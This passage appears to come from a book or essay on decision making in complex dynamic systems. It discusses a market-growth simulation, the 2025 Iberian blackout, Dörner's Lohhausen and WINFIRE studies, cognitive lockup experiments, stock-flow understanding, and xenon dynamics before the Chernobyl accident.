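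In this market, people who have just bought the product tell others about it, so sales lead to more sales. Each sale also leaves one fewer potential customer, and once most people have bought the product, orders fall to whatever is needed for replacements. A manager who expands quickly or cuts prices brings in buyers sooner, which makes the market grow faster. But the market also runs out of customers sooner, and orders fall more steeply, at a time when the manager has new factories to pay for.

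One student's game shows how this happens. Orders rose faster than the factories could fill them, and a backlog built up. The student kept raising the capacity target, which reached 5 million units in quarter 16, even though orders had peaked at about 2.7 million in quarter 12. Capacity grew to 3.7 million in quarter 18, just as orders reached their lowest point. By quarter 21 the firm had lost $475 million, and the student wrote "fire the CEO" in the log. The student later recovered some of this and finished with a loss of $268 million.

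Paich and Sterman created five versions of the market by changing how strongly buyers influenced others and how often customers replaced the product. Each student played up to five games, one in each version. For comparison, Paich and Sterman wrote a simple rule with a target of half the market. It projects demand at its current growth rate, adds capacity when there is a backlog and sets the price at cost plus 25 per cent. Although the rule does not account for the market running out of customers, it earned more than the student in 492 of 565 games.

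Where word of mouth was weak and customers replaced the product often, the students averaged $605 million in profit, compared with $922 million for the rule. Where word of mouth was strong and replacements were rare, the students lost $121 million on average, while the rule made $229 million. The difficult market offers less profit to anyone, but the students also fell much further behind the rule there.

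The rule is a harsher test than its simple form suggests, because it reacts very strongly to growth in demand, and a newcomer could hardly have known that this would work well. The students barely reacted to growth, so they built too little during the boom and were then slow to cut back. The difference between the five markets is better evidence about side effects than the students' worse overall performance, because the students are compared with the same rule in each market.

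The students improved with practice, from 13 per cent of the rule's profit in the first game to 63 per cent in the fifth. But they improved no more in the markets with strong feedback than in the others, so the difference remained. This may be because, with each game, they relied less on current demand and more on the demand they remembered from earlier games. Remembering roughly how large a market became is useful if the next market is similar, but a manager can't learn from it how expansion affects demand.

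Fu and Gonzalez's beer-game players improved much more, but they played 20 games with one unchanging system, while these students played at most five games, each in a different market. The market experiment therefore does not show whether more practice would have taught the students how their own decisions affected demand. Other conditions favored learning, since the students had no time pressure, no random variation and full information after every decision.

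### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, the electricity systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within a minute and a half of the first plants disconnecting. About 55 million people lost power, according to *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026). In the half hour before the collapse, grid operators had raised the voltage through their response to another problem.

Power had begun to swing back and forth across the grid, first between 12:03 and 12:08 and again between 12:19 and 12:22. Bialek traces the first oscillation to the controls of a single renewable plant. In the second, generators in Spain and Portugal swung against those in Eastern Europe. The operators could not safely ignore these swings. In August 1996, swings on lines between California and Oregon grew from 25 to 1,600 megawatts in about 70 seconds and blacked out a large part of western North America (Venkatasubramanian,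 Menuka and colleagues, 2026, *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes*).

Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol. They reconnected transmission lines (Bialek counts 10, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues 11), reduced Spain's exports to France and changed the setting of a direct-current link between the two countries. They also disconnected some reactors, which are large coils that lower the voltage.

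The oscillations died away. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues estimate that damping, which measures how quickly a swing fades, rose from near zero to about 6 per cent after the first oscillation and about 4 per cent after the second. EPRI, a US electricity research institute, however, calculated damping close to zero during the oscillations and concluded that the measures were relatively ineffective. The two estimates may differ partly because they describe different moments, since damping could be poor during a swing and better by its end.

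### How calming the grid raised the voltage

Reactive power links the two problems. It is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that produces it raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A transmission line produces a fairly constant amount whenever it is switched on, and also absorbs an amount that depends on the square of the current it carries.

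Suppose two identical lines each carry one unit of current and absorb one unit of reactive power, two in total. If operators connect two more identical lines and the same current spreads over all four, each carries half a unit of current and absorbs a quarter of a unit of reactive power. The total absorbed falls from two units to one, while the amount the lines produce doubles. Both changes push the voltage up. Cutting exports also raises the voltage because the lines then carry less current, and disconnecting a reactor raises it because the reactor was absorbing reactive power.

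The official investigation, by a panel of 49 experts from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators, confirms this side effect. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the measures as successful against the oscillations and "naturally leading to voltage increase (still within operational range)". Part of the increase was deliberate, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations and raising it is a standard way to damp them.

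It is harder to say how much the measures contributed to the collapse. Bialek writes that they raised voltages significantly and led plants to disconnect. But the final rise began about ten minutes after the second oscillation ended, and Power Magazine reports that by 12:32 voltages had settled below 420 kilovolts, well under Spain's limit of 435. ENTSO-E reports that operators had been connecting reactors, which helped steady the voltage until then, so they were already dealing with the side effect when the final rise began.

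| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnected, with 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnected, with 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
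| 12:33:24 | The last link still carrying power to France stopped |

Each disconnection made the next more likely. Spanish rules required renewable plants to absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When a plant reduced its output or disconnected, it absorbed less and the voltage rose. The power lines also carried less current, which raised the voltage further. The higher voltage led protective equipment to disconnect more plants.

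The automatic emergency system then cut off customers to match demand to the reduced generation. This had its own side effect. Customers' equipment also absorbs reactive power, so disconnecting it pushed the voltage even higher. Bialek notes that blocking this response would not have prevented the blackout.

ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the collapse to many interacting factors. Several conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have and faced no financial penalty. Some protective equipment disconnected plants at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Staff had to switch Spain's reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the final report as calling ineffective voltage control in Spain "the key phenomenon in the incident".

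Bialek describes Portugal's conditions as similar to Spain's, but renewable plants in Portugal help to control the voltage, and the country had no voltage problems until Spain's collapse brought down its grid too. The measures against the oscillations probably reduced Spain's safety margin, and poor voltage control turned the next disturbance into a blackout.

### What the operators could have known

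The operators had good reason to expect the voltage to rise. Grid companies often switch lines off at night, when little current flows, to keep the voltage down, so they know that switching lines on can raise it. Bialek's slides *Iberian blackout* (2026) state that the rise "was NOT unexpected". There had also been warnings. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) shows the first significant voltage fluctuations at 10:30, although they stayed within the normal range.

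Earlier that morning, the Spanish operator had also decided how much voltage support it would need. A power station in Andalusia was out of service, and another had replaced it overnight. According to Gouverneur, the operator concluded after security assessments that it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day. Bialek adds that the operator did call on another plant, which had not connected by the time of the blackout. Only ten conventional stations were providing flexible voltage control, few of them in the south-west, where most of the wind and solar plants are. Voltage has to be controlled locally, so stations elsewhere could do little to help.

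Operators could not easily see how close individual plants were to disconnecting. The Granada transformer disconnected because of high voltage when the main grid beside it was at only 417.9 kilovolts. Albustami and Taha (2025) explain in *The Iberian Blackout* that protective equipment often measures the voltage inside a plant or on the local network behind it, which can differ from the voltage on the control-room screen. A reading well below the official limit therefore gave operators false reassurance. They also had little information about rooftop solar panels and other small generators.

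The Spanish operators knew about the link and were watching the voltage, whereas the MORO team apparently never considered the grass. But the operators had no good measure of how much more the system could take. Their choice also looks worse in hindsight, because the same measures would have attracted little attention if the plants had stayed connected.

Once the cascade had begun, knowing more would not have helped the operators much. Albustami and Taha cite the final report's finding that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only automatic equipment could have limited the rise. The operators could have done more in the morning, when they decided how many power stations to keep available, and in the ten minutes after the second oscillation, when more than a third of the reactor capacity was still unused.

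## Attention to the most visible problem

The Spanish grid operators had two problems to watch, the oscillations and the voltage. The mayor of a town has dozens and can't work on all of them at once, so a great deal depends on which ones the mayor takes up and for how long. Dörner and his colleagues studied this in the simulated town of Lohhausen.

### The mayors of Lohhausen

Forty-eight participants, some of whom received training, each governed the town for ten simulated years over eight two-hour sessions, as Buchner describes. They could change working conditions, taxes, housing policy, leisure facilities and other things by telling an experimenter what to do. They also got their information from the experimenter, whose answers were as broad or detailed as their questions.

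The researchers deliberately kept the goal vague, telling participants only to make sure that the town prospered. The instructions mixed important problems with unimportant ones: many young people were out of work, the swimming pool needed new tiles, and transport links to the surrounding area were poor.

In *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität*, a lecture on the results, Dörner (1983) compared the most and least successful participants. He illustrated the two groups with two participants code-named Konrad and Marcus. For each, he plotted the town's capital, its production, the residents' satisfaction, and the numbers of people looking for a home and without a job over 120 months.

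Dörner traced much of the difference to how participants handled the vague goal. Wanting to make a town "more liveable" or its traffic "better" is a sign that people don't yet know exactly what they want. The good mayors worked out what they meant by prosperity and set priorities accordingly. The poor ones behaved like a repair service, taking up the most conspicuous fault and dropping it as soon as a more conspicuous one appeared. Such a mayor might abandon work on youth unemployment partway through because somebody had complained about the pool.

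Within a session, successful mayors stayed with one topic for a long stretch, went into detail where necessary and then returned to the main question, while unsuccessful mayors hopped from topic to topic or got stuck on a detail. Both groups asked similar questions at first, but the successful mayors later asked fewer and more specific ones. They also tended to repeat the answers aloud, for instance that 353 school leavers had no training place.

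The repair-service mayors made fewer decisions than the good mayors, both in total and for each aim they pursued. The good mayors worked in more areas at once and supported each main measure with others, so that a building programme, for example, came with a plan to pay for it. They usually made their decisions all at once at the end of a session, while the poor mayors scattered theirs throughout it. The good mayors could therefore set priorities without ignoring every problem but one.

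### Measuring a change of direction

To measure how much a mayor changed direction, Dörner compared decision profiles, which show how the mayor's decisions in one session were spread over the different areas of town policy. He correlated the profiles of successive sessions, which gives seven correlations for eight sessions. A correlation is close to 1 if the mayor favoured the same areas both times and close to 0 if the first profile does not help predict the second.

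The following invented figures show how this works. Each number is a count of decisions.

| Area | Steady mayor, session 1 | Steady mayor, session 2 | Switching mayor, session 1 | Switching mayor, session 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 6 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Jobs | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Factory | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Finance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Leisure | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The correlation is 0.93 for the steady mayor and −0.07 for the switching mayor, who has moved from housing and jobs to finance. In the real study, the good mayors had relatively high correlations and the poor mayors had low ones.

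A low correlation is not always a bad sign, because a mayor who has solved the housing shortage ought to move on. A high one could also come from stubbornly repeating a failing policy. When a mayor makes only ten decisions in a session, one or two more or fewer in some area can also change the correlation considerably. The poor mayors made fewer decisions, so their profiles would probably have looked somewhat less consistent even if their intentions had been just as steady.

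### What the comparison leaves open

Dörner said he compared extreme groups because they make the differences vivid and show the range of behaviour. But the comparison leaves out everyone in the middle, so it can't show how closely steadiness and success went together among all 48 participants. The two extreme groups would look the same whether average mayors were as steady as the best or as erratic as the worst.

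Sorting people by their results also makes it hard to separate cause from effect. A mayor whose town is declining hears more complaints and has better reasons to change course. This could explain why the two groups' questions differed only later in the game, when some towns may already have been doing badly. Erratic governing and the town's decline probably made each other worse.

The vague goal also makes overall scores hard to interpret. Participants had to decide what prosperity meant, so a score partly measures whether their idea of it matched the researchers'. A mayor who spent the town's capital on housing may have achieved exactly what they intended. This objection is weaker for extreme results, since a town that is poor, short of homes and full of unhappy residents is in trouble by almost any standard.

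Self-confidence was related to success in Lohhausen, but Buchner notes that the researchers measured it after the game, when a good result could have raised it. He adds that confidence may have helped simply because participants had to get all their information by questioning the experimenter. Dörner reported that intelligence did not explain who did well, but Buchner found the later evidence much less clear.

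### One fire while two others spread

The commander in the WINFIRE simulation has minutes to act, rather than the sixteen hours the mayors had. Dörner and Güss describe a participant who said, when the first serious fire broke out, "I will deal with this one fire first." He sent trucks and helicopters to it and cut down trees to stop it spreading. Meanwhile, two other fires broke out and came close to the towns, and one of them grew too large for his units to handle.

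He had probably seen the fires, because they show up bright yellow and red against dark green forest. His decision had some basis, since some fires in the simulation go out by themselves. But he couldn't know whether these would, and he didn't check on them.

Unlike the repair-service mayors, who dropped a problem too soon, this participant held on to his for too long. In both cases, people chose the problem that already had their attention, or had just caught it, without comparing it with the others.

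A single case can't show how much such behaviour harms performance. In *Strategies, tactics, and errors in dynamic decision making in an Asian sample*, 103 students in the Philippines each played the same 11-minute game twice. New fires started in nine half-minute periods. Observers measured the behaviour by counting how many of these periods a player spent attending to only one fire although others had been burning for more than five seconds.

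In the first game, keeping to a single fire had no relation to the amount of forest saved (the correlation was 0.02). The game was so hard that almost nothing could have predicted success. Players saved only 50 per cent of the forest on average, and about 45 per cent would have survived without any action. In the second game they saved 63 per cent, and those who kept to a single fire tended to lose more forest (the correlation was −0.47). Players also kept to a single fire less often than in the first game.

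The researchers then grouped the players by their behaviour in the second game. One group of 35 kept to a single fire in an average of 5.8 of the nine periods and saved 55 per cent of the forest. The other 60 players did so in an average of 1.2 periods and saved 68 per cent. However, the first group also made twice as many mistakes with the commands, such as sending a truck to a fire without ordering it to extinguish anything. Players who are still struggling with the controls have little time for a second fire, so their narrow focus may be partly due to a lack of skill at the game. The total number of commands players gave had no reliable relation to success in either game.

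### Several faults at once

The commander who kept to one fire is a case of cognitive lock-up. The usual example is Eastern Air Lines flight 401 in 1972. A warning about the landing gear led the pilot to break off the landing and switch on the autopilot to work on the problem. The aircraft then began to lose height. The crew missed an altitude alarm and a remark from air traffic control, and most of the people on board died in the crash.

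The term "cognitive lockup" goes back to an experiment that Moray and Rotenberg published in 1989. They recorded the eye movements of participants who supervised a simulated heating and water system with four subsystems. *Developing a Model of Cognitive Lockup for User Interface Engineering* (Mioch, Looije and Neerincx, 2010) describes the two main situations, one with a single fault and one in which a second fault appeared in a different subsystem before the participant could have dealt with the first. Participants took much longer to turn to the second fault than to the first. Moray and Rotenberg concluded that people can process only a limited amount of information at a time.

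Such a delay is not necessarily a mistake, because someone who is already repairing one problem has to get to the next one late. In *The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making* (Kerstholt, Passenier and colleagues, 1996), participants supervised four independent subsystems of a ship. When one deviated from its normal state, they had to request further information and find the cause before they could choose the right correction. If another fault appeared in the meantime, they could stabilise that subsystem to gain time to finish the first diagnosis.

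Most participants never used this option. They dealt with the faults one after another and largely stopped monitoring the other subsystems while diagnosing. This behavior is better evidence of lock-up than a delay alone, because a brief interruption would have protected the second subsystem without sacrificing the first. Individuals differed widely, though, and some may not have understood how much time the option could save them.

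Kerstholt and Passenier (2000), in *Fault management in supervisory control*, found the same one-at-a-time approach among 39 students training for careers at sea. Some of the alarms in this version were false, which changed how often participants checked the subsystems and lengthened the time they needed to solve problems. Handling faults in strict order was especially unhelpful here because a fault could spread to other parts of the system.

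In a second experiment, 30 students had help from a computer program. It gave some of them the correct action immediately, while others had to enter the symptoms first. The advice was the same, but students who only received it took more wrong actions. Those who had entered the symptoms also worked in a more structured way after the researchers removed the program, although they did not perform better. The experiment didn't measure how soon students turned to a second fault, so it doesn't show that entering symptoms prevents lock-up.

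### Seeing the second fault and leaving it

Operators who neglect a second fault may have missed it, or they may have seen it and decided to carry on with the first. Meij (2004) tried to find out which in *Sticking to plans*, using a simulation of shipboard fires. Participants had to click on each fire to show they had detected it, then diagnose it and choose a treatment. According to Mioch and colleagues, participants detected the second fire but didn't deal with it until they had put out the first. Making the first diagnosis harder made no difference, which counts against the idea that people lacked the mental capacity to switch.

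Meij concluded that people make a biased decision to stay. They stayed less often when the benefit of switching clearly outweighed the drawbacks, but some stayed even then. This explanation fits the fire simulation better than it fits flight 401, whose crew apparently never noticed that they were descending. The participants in Kerstholt's first study were more like the crew, since they stopped looking at the other subsystems. It probably matters whether a new fault appears on the screen the operator is already using or the operator has to check elsewhere to find it.

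### When one problem at a time is right

Switching has a cost. People are slower and make more mistakes after changing tasks, and an interrupted diagnosis may have to start again. The aviation safety article *Cognitive Lockup* accordingly describes finishing one task before starting the next as the most efficient way of working. A simple rule shows when it is also safe. If r is the time still needed for the present fault, n the time needed for the new one and d the time until the new fault does lasting damage, the supervisor can finish the present fault first as long as

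r + n ≤ d

Suppose the present fault needs another three minutes and the new one needs five. If the new fault does damage after ten minutes, the supervisor can finish the first repair and still complete the second by the eighth minute, so switching immediately would gain nothing. If the damage comes after six minutes, finishing the first repair would make the second two minutes late, and the supervisor should normally switch unless the first fault is more serious. If a one-minute measure could hold the new fault steady, as in Kerstholt's ship, it would be best to take it and then return to the first fault.

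The supervisor can apply this rule only after looking at the new fault long enough to estimate d. Repairing faults one at a time is often sensible, but it is almost always sensible to look at a new fault before finishing the current repair.

To identify lock-up, an experimenter therefore has to create a situation in which finishing first is clearly wrong. Schreuder and Mioch (2011) did this with a version of Meij's ship in *The effect of time pressure and task completion*. Their 46 participants were mostly students and staff of TNO, a Dutch research institute. To find the right treatment for a fire, participants asked up to four questions, such as whether anyone was injured or whether oil was burning. For an ordinary fire, each answer took four seconds to appear.

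In eight of the 25 rounds, an urgent fire broke out while the participant was working on an ordinary one. Participants gained one point for putting out an ordinary fire and lost one if they failed. For an urgent fire, they gained or lost three. The researchers set the times so that anyone who finished putting out the ordinary fire first would lose the urgent one and end the round with −2 points. When there was plenty of time for the ordinary fire, a participant who switched at once could put out both and score 4.

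The urgent fire appeared either early, after participants had asked one question, or late, after they had asked three. Participants finished the ordinary fire first in 11 per cent of the early cases and 43 per cent of the late ones. Those who switched took longer to do so when the first task was nearly done, an average of 5.9 seconds rather than 4.1. Singh (2025) discusses a similar tendency to finish a task already begun in airline pilots, who sometimes continue an unstable approach to the runway when they should break off and try again.

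Some participants who finished first may not have been biased. The screen showed how long the ordinary fire would last but not how long the urgent one would, and with only one question left, a short delay may have seemed harmless. In rounds with little time, participants also knew that switching meant losing the ordinary fire, which left them with 2 points at best. Finishing first would earn them 4 points if they then saved the urgent fire too, so it was a reasonable gamble for anyone who put the chance of saving both above two in three.

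This excuse does not apply when there was plenty of time, because participants could have controlled both fires by switching, yet they finished the ordinary fire first about as often. Each situation came up twice, and practice reduced the share of cases in which participants finished the ordinary fire first from 34 per cent to 21. But participants were still drawn to finish a nearly completed task the second time, after many of them had already seen an urgent fire burn out of control.

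### The effect of pressure

Schreuder and Mioch found no effect of time pressure, but Looije and Mioch saw signs of one in a more realistic setting, an advanced flight simulator. They measured how long 16 professional pilots took to start on a new high-priority task. They report in *The effect of task load on the occurrence of cognitive lockup* that time pressure and a larger number of tasks both seemed to make lock-up more likely.

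The two results conflict less than they seem to. Schreuder and Mioch used a fixed deadline and only one additional fire, and they warned that a deadline that changes as the situation develops might have a different effect. The pilots had more to do, and a busy pilot may start a new task late for a good reason, such as leaving the previous one in a safe state. Measuring delay distinguishes this from lock-up less well than a scoring system in which staying on the current task always gives a worse score.

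Pressure can also make people switch between problems too often instead of fixating on one. Schreuder and Mioch cite experiments by Grootjen, Neerincx and Veltman in which participants had to handle several emergencies on a ship. Under the heaviest load, participants switched between tasks much more often than the best strategy required, much like the mayors who performed poorly in Lohhausen. Telling an overloaded supervisor to switch sooner could therefore make matters worse.

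## Judging from the current reading and losing the history

A supervisor who looks at every part of a system can still misjudge it, because current readings show only its present state. Two systems with the same reading can be heading in opposite directions.

### What a single reading leaves out

A stock is the amount present at the start, plus everything that has flowed in since, minus everything that has flowed out. From one period to the next:

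S(t) = S(t−1) + in(t) − out(t)

Here S is the stock, and "in" and "out" are the flows during the period. When the flows are continuous, the sum becomes an integral:

S(T) = S(0) + ∫₀ᵀ (in − out) dt

*Bathtub Dynamics* (Booth Sweeney and Sterman, 2000) used a bath to test whether people understand how inflow and outflow change a level over time. The bath starts with 100 litres and steadily loses 50 litres a second. The tap delivers 75 litres a second for the first four seconds and 25 for the next four. The water therefore rises by 25 litres a second to 200 litres, then falls at the same rate back to 100. It reaches 150 litres after two seconds and again after six, so someone who knows only that figure can't tell whether the bath is filling or emptying.

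Comparing a stock's inflow and outflow shows whether it is rising or falling, so anyone who can see both flows doesn't need the history. The history matters when a flow is hidden or depends on a second stock that no instrument shows. But many people get the direction wrong even when they can see both flows.

### The department store

Booth Sweeney and Sterman gave graduate students a picture of a bath and graphs of its flows, and asked them to draw the amount of water over time. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) report in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* that fewer than half drew it correctly. They tried to find out why, mainly with a task about a department store. A graph shows how many people enter and leave the store each minute for half an hour, and four questions follow. The first group to answer them was 173 graduate students at MIT, all of whom had studied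 calculus.

| Question | Correct answer | Students who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| When did the most people enter? | Minute 4 | 96% |
| When did the most people leave? | Minute 21 | 95% |
| When were the most people in the store? | Minute 13 | 44% |
| When were the fewest people in the store? | Minute 30 | 31% |

The last two questions require no arithmetic. More people enter than leave until minute 13, and more leave than enter afterwards, so the store is fullest when the two lines cross. The area between the lines is twice as large after the crossing as before it, so the store loses more people after the peak than it gained before it and is emptiest at minute 30.

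Nearly three in ten students thought the store was fullest at minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the widest margin. The store was filling fastest then, but it kept filling for another five minutes. A similar share thought it was emptiest at minute 17, when it was emptying fastest. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock rises and falls in step with its flows. Someone using this heuristic would conclude that a government reduces its debt by halving its deficit, although the debt grows as long as there is any deficit.

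They then tested other explanations. The graph might have contained too much information, so they gave 271 students a version with only 12 minutes of data and smaller numbers. Some saw a line graph and others a bar chart, a table or a written list. Overall, 56 per cent knew when the store was fullest and 46 per cent when it was emptiest. No format made a reliable difference, and neither did replacing the store with a bath or two moving cars, although only 47 students took part in that last comparison.

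Lack of effort could also have explained the wrong answers. In one experiment, students could leave as soon as all four answers were right, and otherwise had to stay for an hour. On the first attempt, 16 per cent answered the third question correctly and 13 per cent the fourth, no better than students without this incentive. After each attempt they learned which answers were wrong. The success rate did not pass 80 per cent on both questions until the sixth attempt, and some students never found the answers.

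In the most basic test, a store starts empty, and every minute ten people enter and five leave. Students write down how many people are inside after each of the first five minutes. The correct answers are 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Of 37 students, 18 got this wrong, and most of those 18 wrote 5 every time, which is the change per minute.

In the last experiment, 282 students used graphs of the flows into and out of the store to draw the number of people inside. When the flows were constant, 83 per cent drew the right shape, but only 19 per cent did when the number of people entering rose in an S-shaped curve. In about seven in ten of the wrong drawings, students had copied the shape of the inflow or of the difference between the flows.

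### Changing the question

Other researchers suspected that the tasks measured something besides an understanding of stocks. In *On the importance of behavioral operational research*, Hämäläinen, Luoma and Saarinen report that the tasks produced opposite results depending on the description, the wording of the questions and the use of graphs.

Fischer and Degen, in *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format*, tested this with 277 students and members of the public. In the original type of graph task, participants had to draw flows that would produce a given stock, and only 16 per cent succeeded. When the problems were in words, with few or no numbers, 86 per cent answered correctly. In one of these, a tap had been running into a leaky bath for ten minutes, and participants had to choose how to keep the water at its current level. Almost all of them (98 per cent) correctly chose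 to close the tap a little. On a harder question, about carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, 70 per cent answered correctly.

Some errors came from the drawing itself. Many participants knew that a stable stock needs equal flows, but 22 per cent drew the two flows as parallel lines, one above the other, instead of as a single line.

Fischer and Degen gave 30 participants the written department-store task and told half of them that the store contained 32 people at the start. Of this half, 80 per cent answered correctly, compared with 40 per cent of the others, even though the starting number has no bearing on when the store is fullest or emptiest. Some people probably try to calculate a running total and give up when they have no number to start from. This would also help explain why many of the MIT students said that the answers could not be determined.

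Fischer and Gonzalez (2013), in *Seeing the forest for the trees predicts accumulation decisions*, used the same graph but added new questions. Their 148 participants answered the usual questions about single minutes, and also said whether the number of people in the store was increasing, decreasing or stable during each of two periods. On the usual questions, 20 and 16 per cent answered correctly, compared with 57 and 77 per cent on the new ones. Participants' confidence was related to their accuracy only on the new questions.

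The new questions were easier, though. They divided the half hour at the point where the lines cross, which participants otherwise have to find for themselves. They also offered three options, so a person guessing would be right a third of the time. Fischer and Degen considered a similar objection to their verbal tasks and replied that these had the same structure as the originals, with one stock, one inflow and one outflow. That is true, but a question about a tap doesn't require anyone to follow flows that change from minute to minute.

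These studies suggest that most people understand how a bath fills. But people did badly when they had to work from changing numbers and graphs, as supervisors usually do. A supervisor who asks "is it still rising?" is more likely to read such a display correctly than one who looks for the most striking point on the curve.

It is also unclear how much the paper tasks reveal about managing a real stock. In *Illuminating the Logic of Stock Management Failure*, Strohhecker gave students at a German business school five such tasks and a simulated warehouse to run for 26 weeks. Students who did better on the tasks tended to have lower costs, but their scores explained only about a tenth of the differences in cost. Among the 63 students with complete records, the link was no longer reliable once Strohhecker accounted for intelligence and knowledge of economics. The sample was small and these abilities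 overlap, so the study can't separate them well, but it suggests that understanding how stocks accumulate is only one part of controlling them. Of the 72 students who completed the game, 33 did worse than they would have by simply ordering whatever customers had ordered.

### Misread situations in the microworlds

Participants in the simulations that Dörner and Güss observed received no graph of the flows, so they had to notice for themselves that a number had been changing over time.

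One MORO team sprayed insecticide against the tsetse flies. After a year the fly count had gone from about 30,000 to 30,500, so the team concluded that the spraying was useless and stopped. The fly population then rose, which was catastrophic for the herd.

The nearly constant count meant about as many flies were dying as were hatching. Spraying had added to the deaths and held back a population that would otherwise have grown. Two similar counts can't prove this, because a population that was already stable would look the same if the insecticide did nothing. But according to the instructions, the number of flies had increased, so the levelling off was a sign that the spraying was working. The team compared this year's count with last year's, but the useful comparison was with what the count would have been without spraying.

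A CHOCO FINE team was puzzled by low monthly sales of its nut chocolate, since demand had been high and the factory had made a corresponding amount. The team decided that dealers had gone to a competitor with better offers. A table on the screen showed that sales were low because the factory had made no nut chocolate in the first half of the month.

Suppose dealers order 100 boxes a week and go elsewhere if there are none. The factory makes nothing in the first two weeks and 200 boxes in each of the last two:

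| Week | Orders | Production | Sales | Left in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Month | 400 | 400 | 200 | 200 |

The monthly totals show that orders equalled production, sales were half what was expected and 200 boxes were unsold. A manager who sees only the bottom row could easily blame the competition and offer a discount, even though dealers bought everything that was in stock when they wanted it.

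In WINFIRE, participants often did nothing at the start, when the map showed no fires. "There is no fire, so I can wait!" said one. They had already played a practice version in which they could see that the trucks were slow and fires spread quickly. It would have made sense to station units near the towns straight away, as the students in Brehmer and Nählinder's first firefighting experiment did, because waiting meant that every truck would set out after the fire had begun to grow.

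Another MORO team made a similar mistake more slowly. They considered enlarging the pasture but dropped the idea after calculating that there was enough for the present herd. They didn't ask how large the herd would become.

### A reactor that depends on its past

In these cases the participants could have found the history by asking, looking at another table or remembering the practice round. In a nuclear reactor, an important part of the history is in a substance that operators can't see. A reactor keeps running because splitting atoms release neutrons that split other atoms. Xenon-135, a by-product, absorbs neutrons very strongly, which slows the reaction. Most of it forms when another by-product, iodine-135, decays. Iodine-135 has a half-life of about 6.6 hours, and xenon-135 has one of about 9.1 hours.

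Each substance is a stock with its own balance:

dI/dt = γ_I·F − λ_I·I

dX/dt = γ_X·F + λ_I·I − λ_X·X − σ·φ·X

I and X are the amounts of iodine and xenon, and F is the number of atoms splitting per hour. The two γs are the shares of splits that produce each substance, and xenon's share is small. The λs are the decay rates, equal to 0.693 divided by the half-life, or about 0.105 per hour for iodine and 0.076 for xenon. The last term is the rate at which neutrons destroy xenon, which depends on the density of neutrons, φ, and on how readily xenon captures them, σ. F and φ rise and fall with the reactor's power.

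If operators shut the reactor down, F and φ drop almost to zero, and the second equation becomes

dX/dt = λ_I·I − λ_X·X

Xenon still forms from the iodine made earlier, but neutrons no longer destroy it. Xenon therefore builds up until too little iodine remains to replace what decays.

For a rough calculation, suppose that neutrons at full power remove xenon at a rate of 0.25 per hour, and ignore the small amount that comes directly from splitting atoms. A reactor that has run at full power for several days has settled into a balance, in which neutrons account for about 77 per cent of the xenon lost and decay for the rest. If the power then drops suddenly to zero or to half, the amount of xenon changes as follows, with the original level set at 100:

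| Hours after the drop | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power at zero | 100 | 165 | 181 | 173 | 130 | 101 |
| Power at half | 100 | 125 | 124 | 116 | 99 | 92 |

After a full shutdown, the xenon peaks at about eight hours and takes about 25 to return to almost its original level. Immediately after the shutdown it is rising by a quarter of its level per hour, while at 25 hours it is falling by about 5 per cent per hour. Even a perfect xenon meter would give nearly the same reading both times, so an operator would also need to know how much iodine was left, or how the reactor had been running since the day before.

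### Chernobyl, 25 and 26 April 1986

The staff at Chernobyl's fourth reactor wanted to test whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the emergency generators took over. They planned to run the test at 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat, between a fifth and a third of the reactor's rated 3,200.

The times below come from INSAG-7, a 1992 report by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency. The margin is the equivalent number of neutron-absorbing control rods still in the reactor. As xenon builds up, operators have to withdraw rods to maintain power, so the margin shrinks. The rules required them to shut the reactor down if the margin fell below 15.

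| Time | Power (MW of heat) | Margin (rods) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | About 3,200 | 31 | Operators began to reduce the power |
| 03:47 | 1,600 | – | The reactor reached half power |
| 07:10 | About 1,600 | 13.2 | The reactor stayed at half power |
| 14:00 | About 1,600 | – | The grid controller in Kyiv asked for a delay because the grid needed the electricity |
| 23:10 | About 1,600 | 26 | Operators began to reduce the power again |
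| 26 April, 00:00 | Falling | – | The night shift took over |
| 00:05 | 720 | – | The power continued to fall |
| 00:28 | From about 500 to 30 | – | The power collapsed during a change between control systems |
| About 01:00 | 200 | – | Operators steadied the reactor |
| 01:22:30 | 200 | About 8 | Analysts calculated this margin after the accident |
| 01:23:04 | 200 | – | The test began |
| 01:23:40 | About 200 | – | An operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the reactor exploded within seconds |

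The margin on 25 April roughly follows the calculation for half power. In the calculation, xenon peaks between five and six hours after the power drop, and the recorded margin was low at 07:10. By 23:10 the xenon would have been back near its original level, and the margin had recovered to 26.

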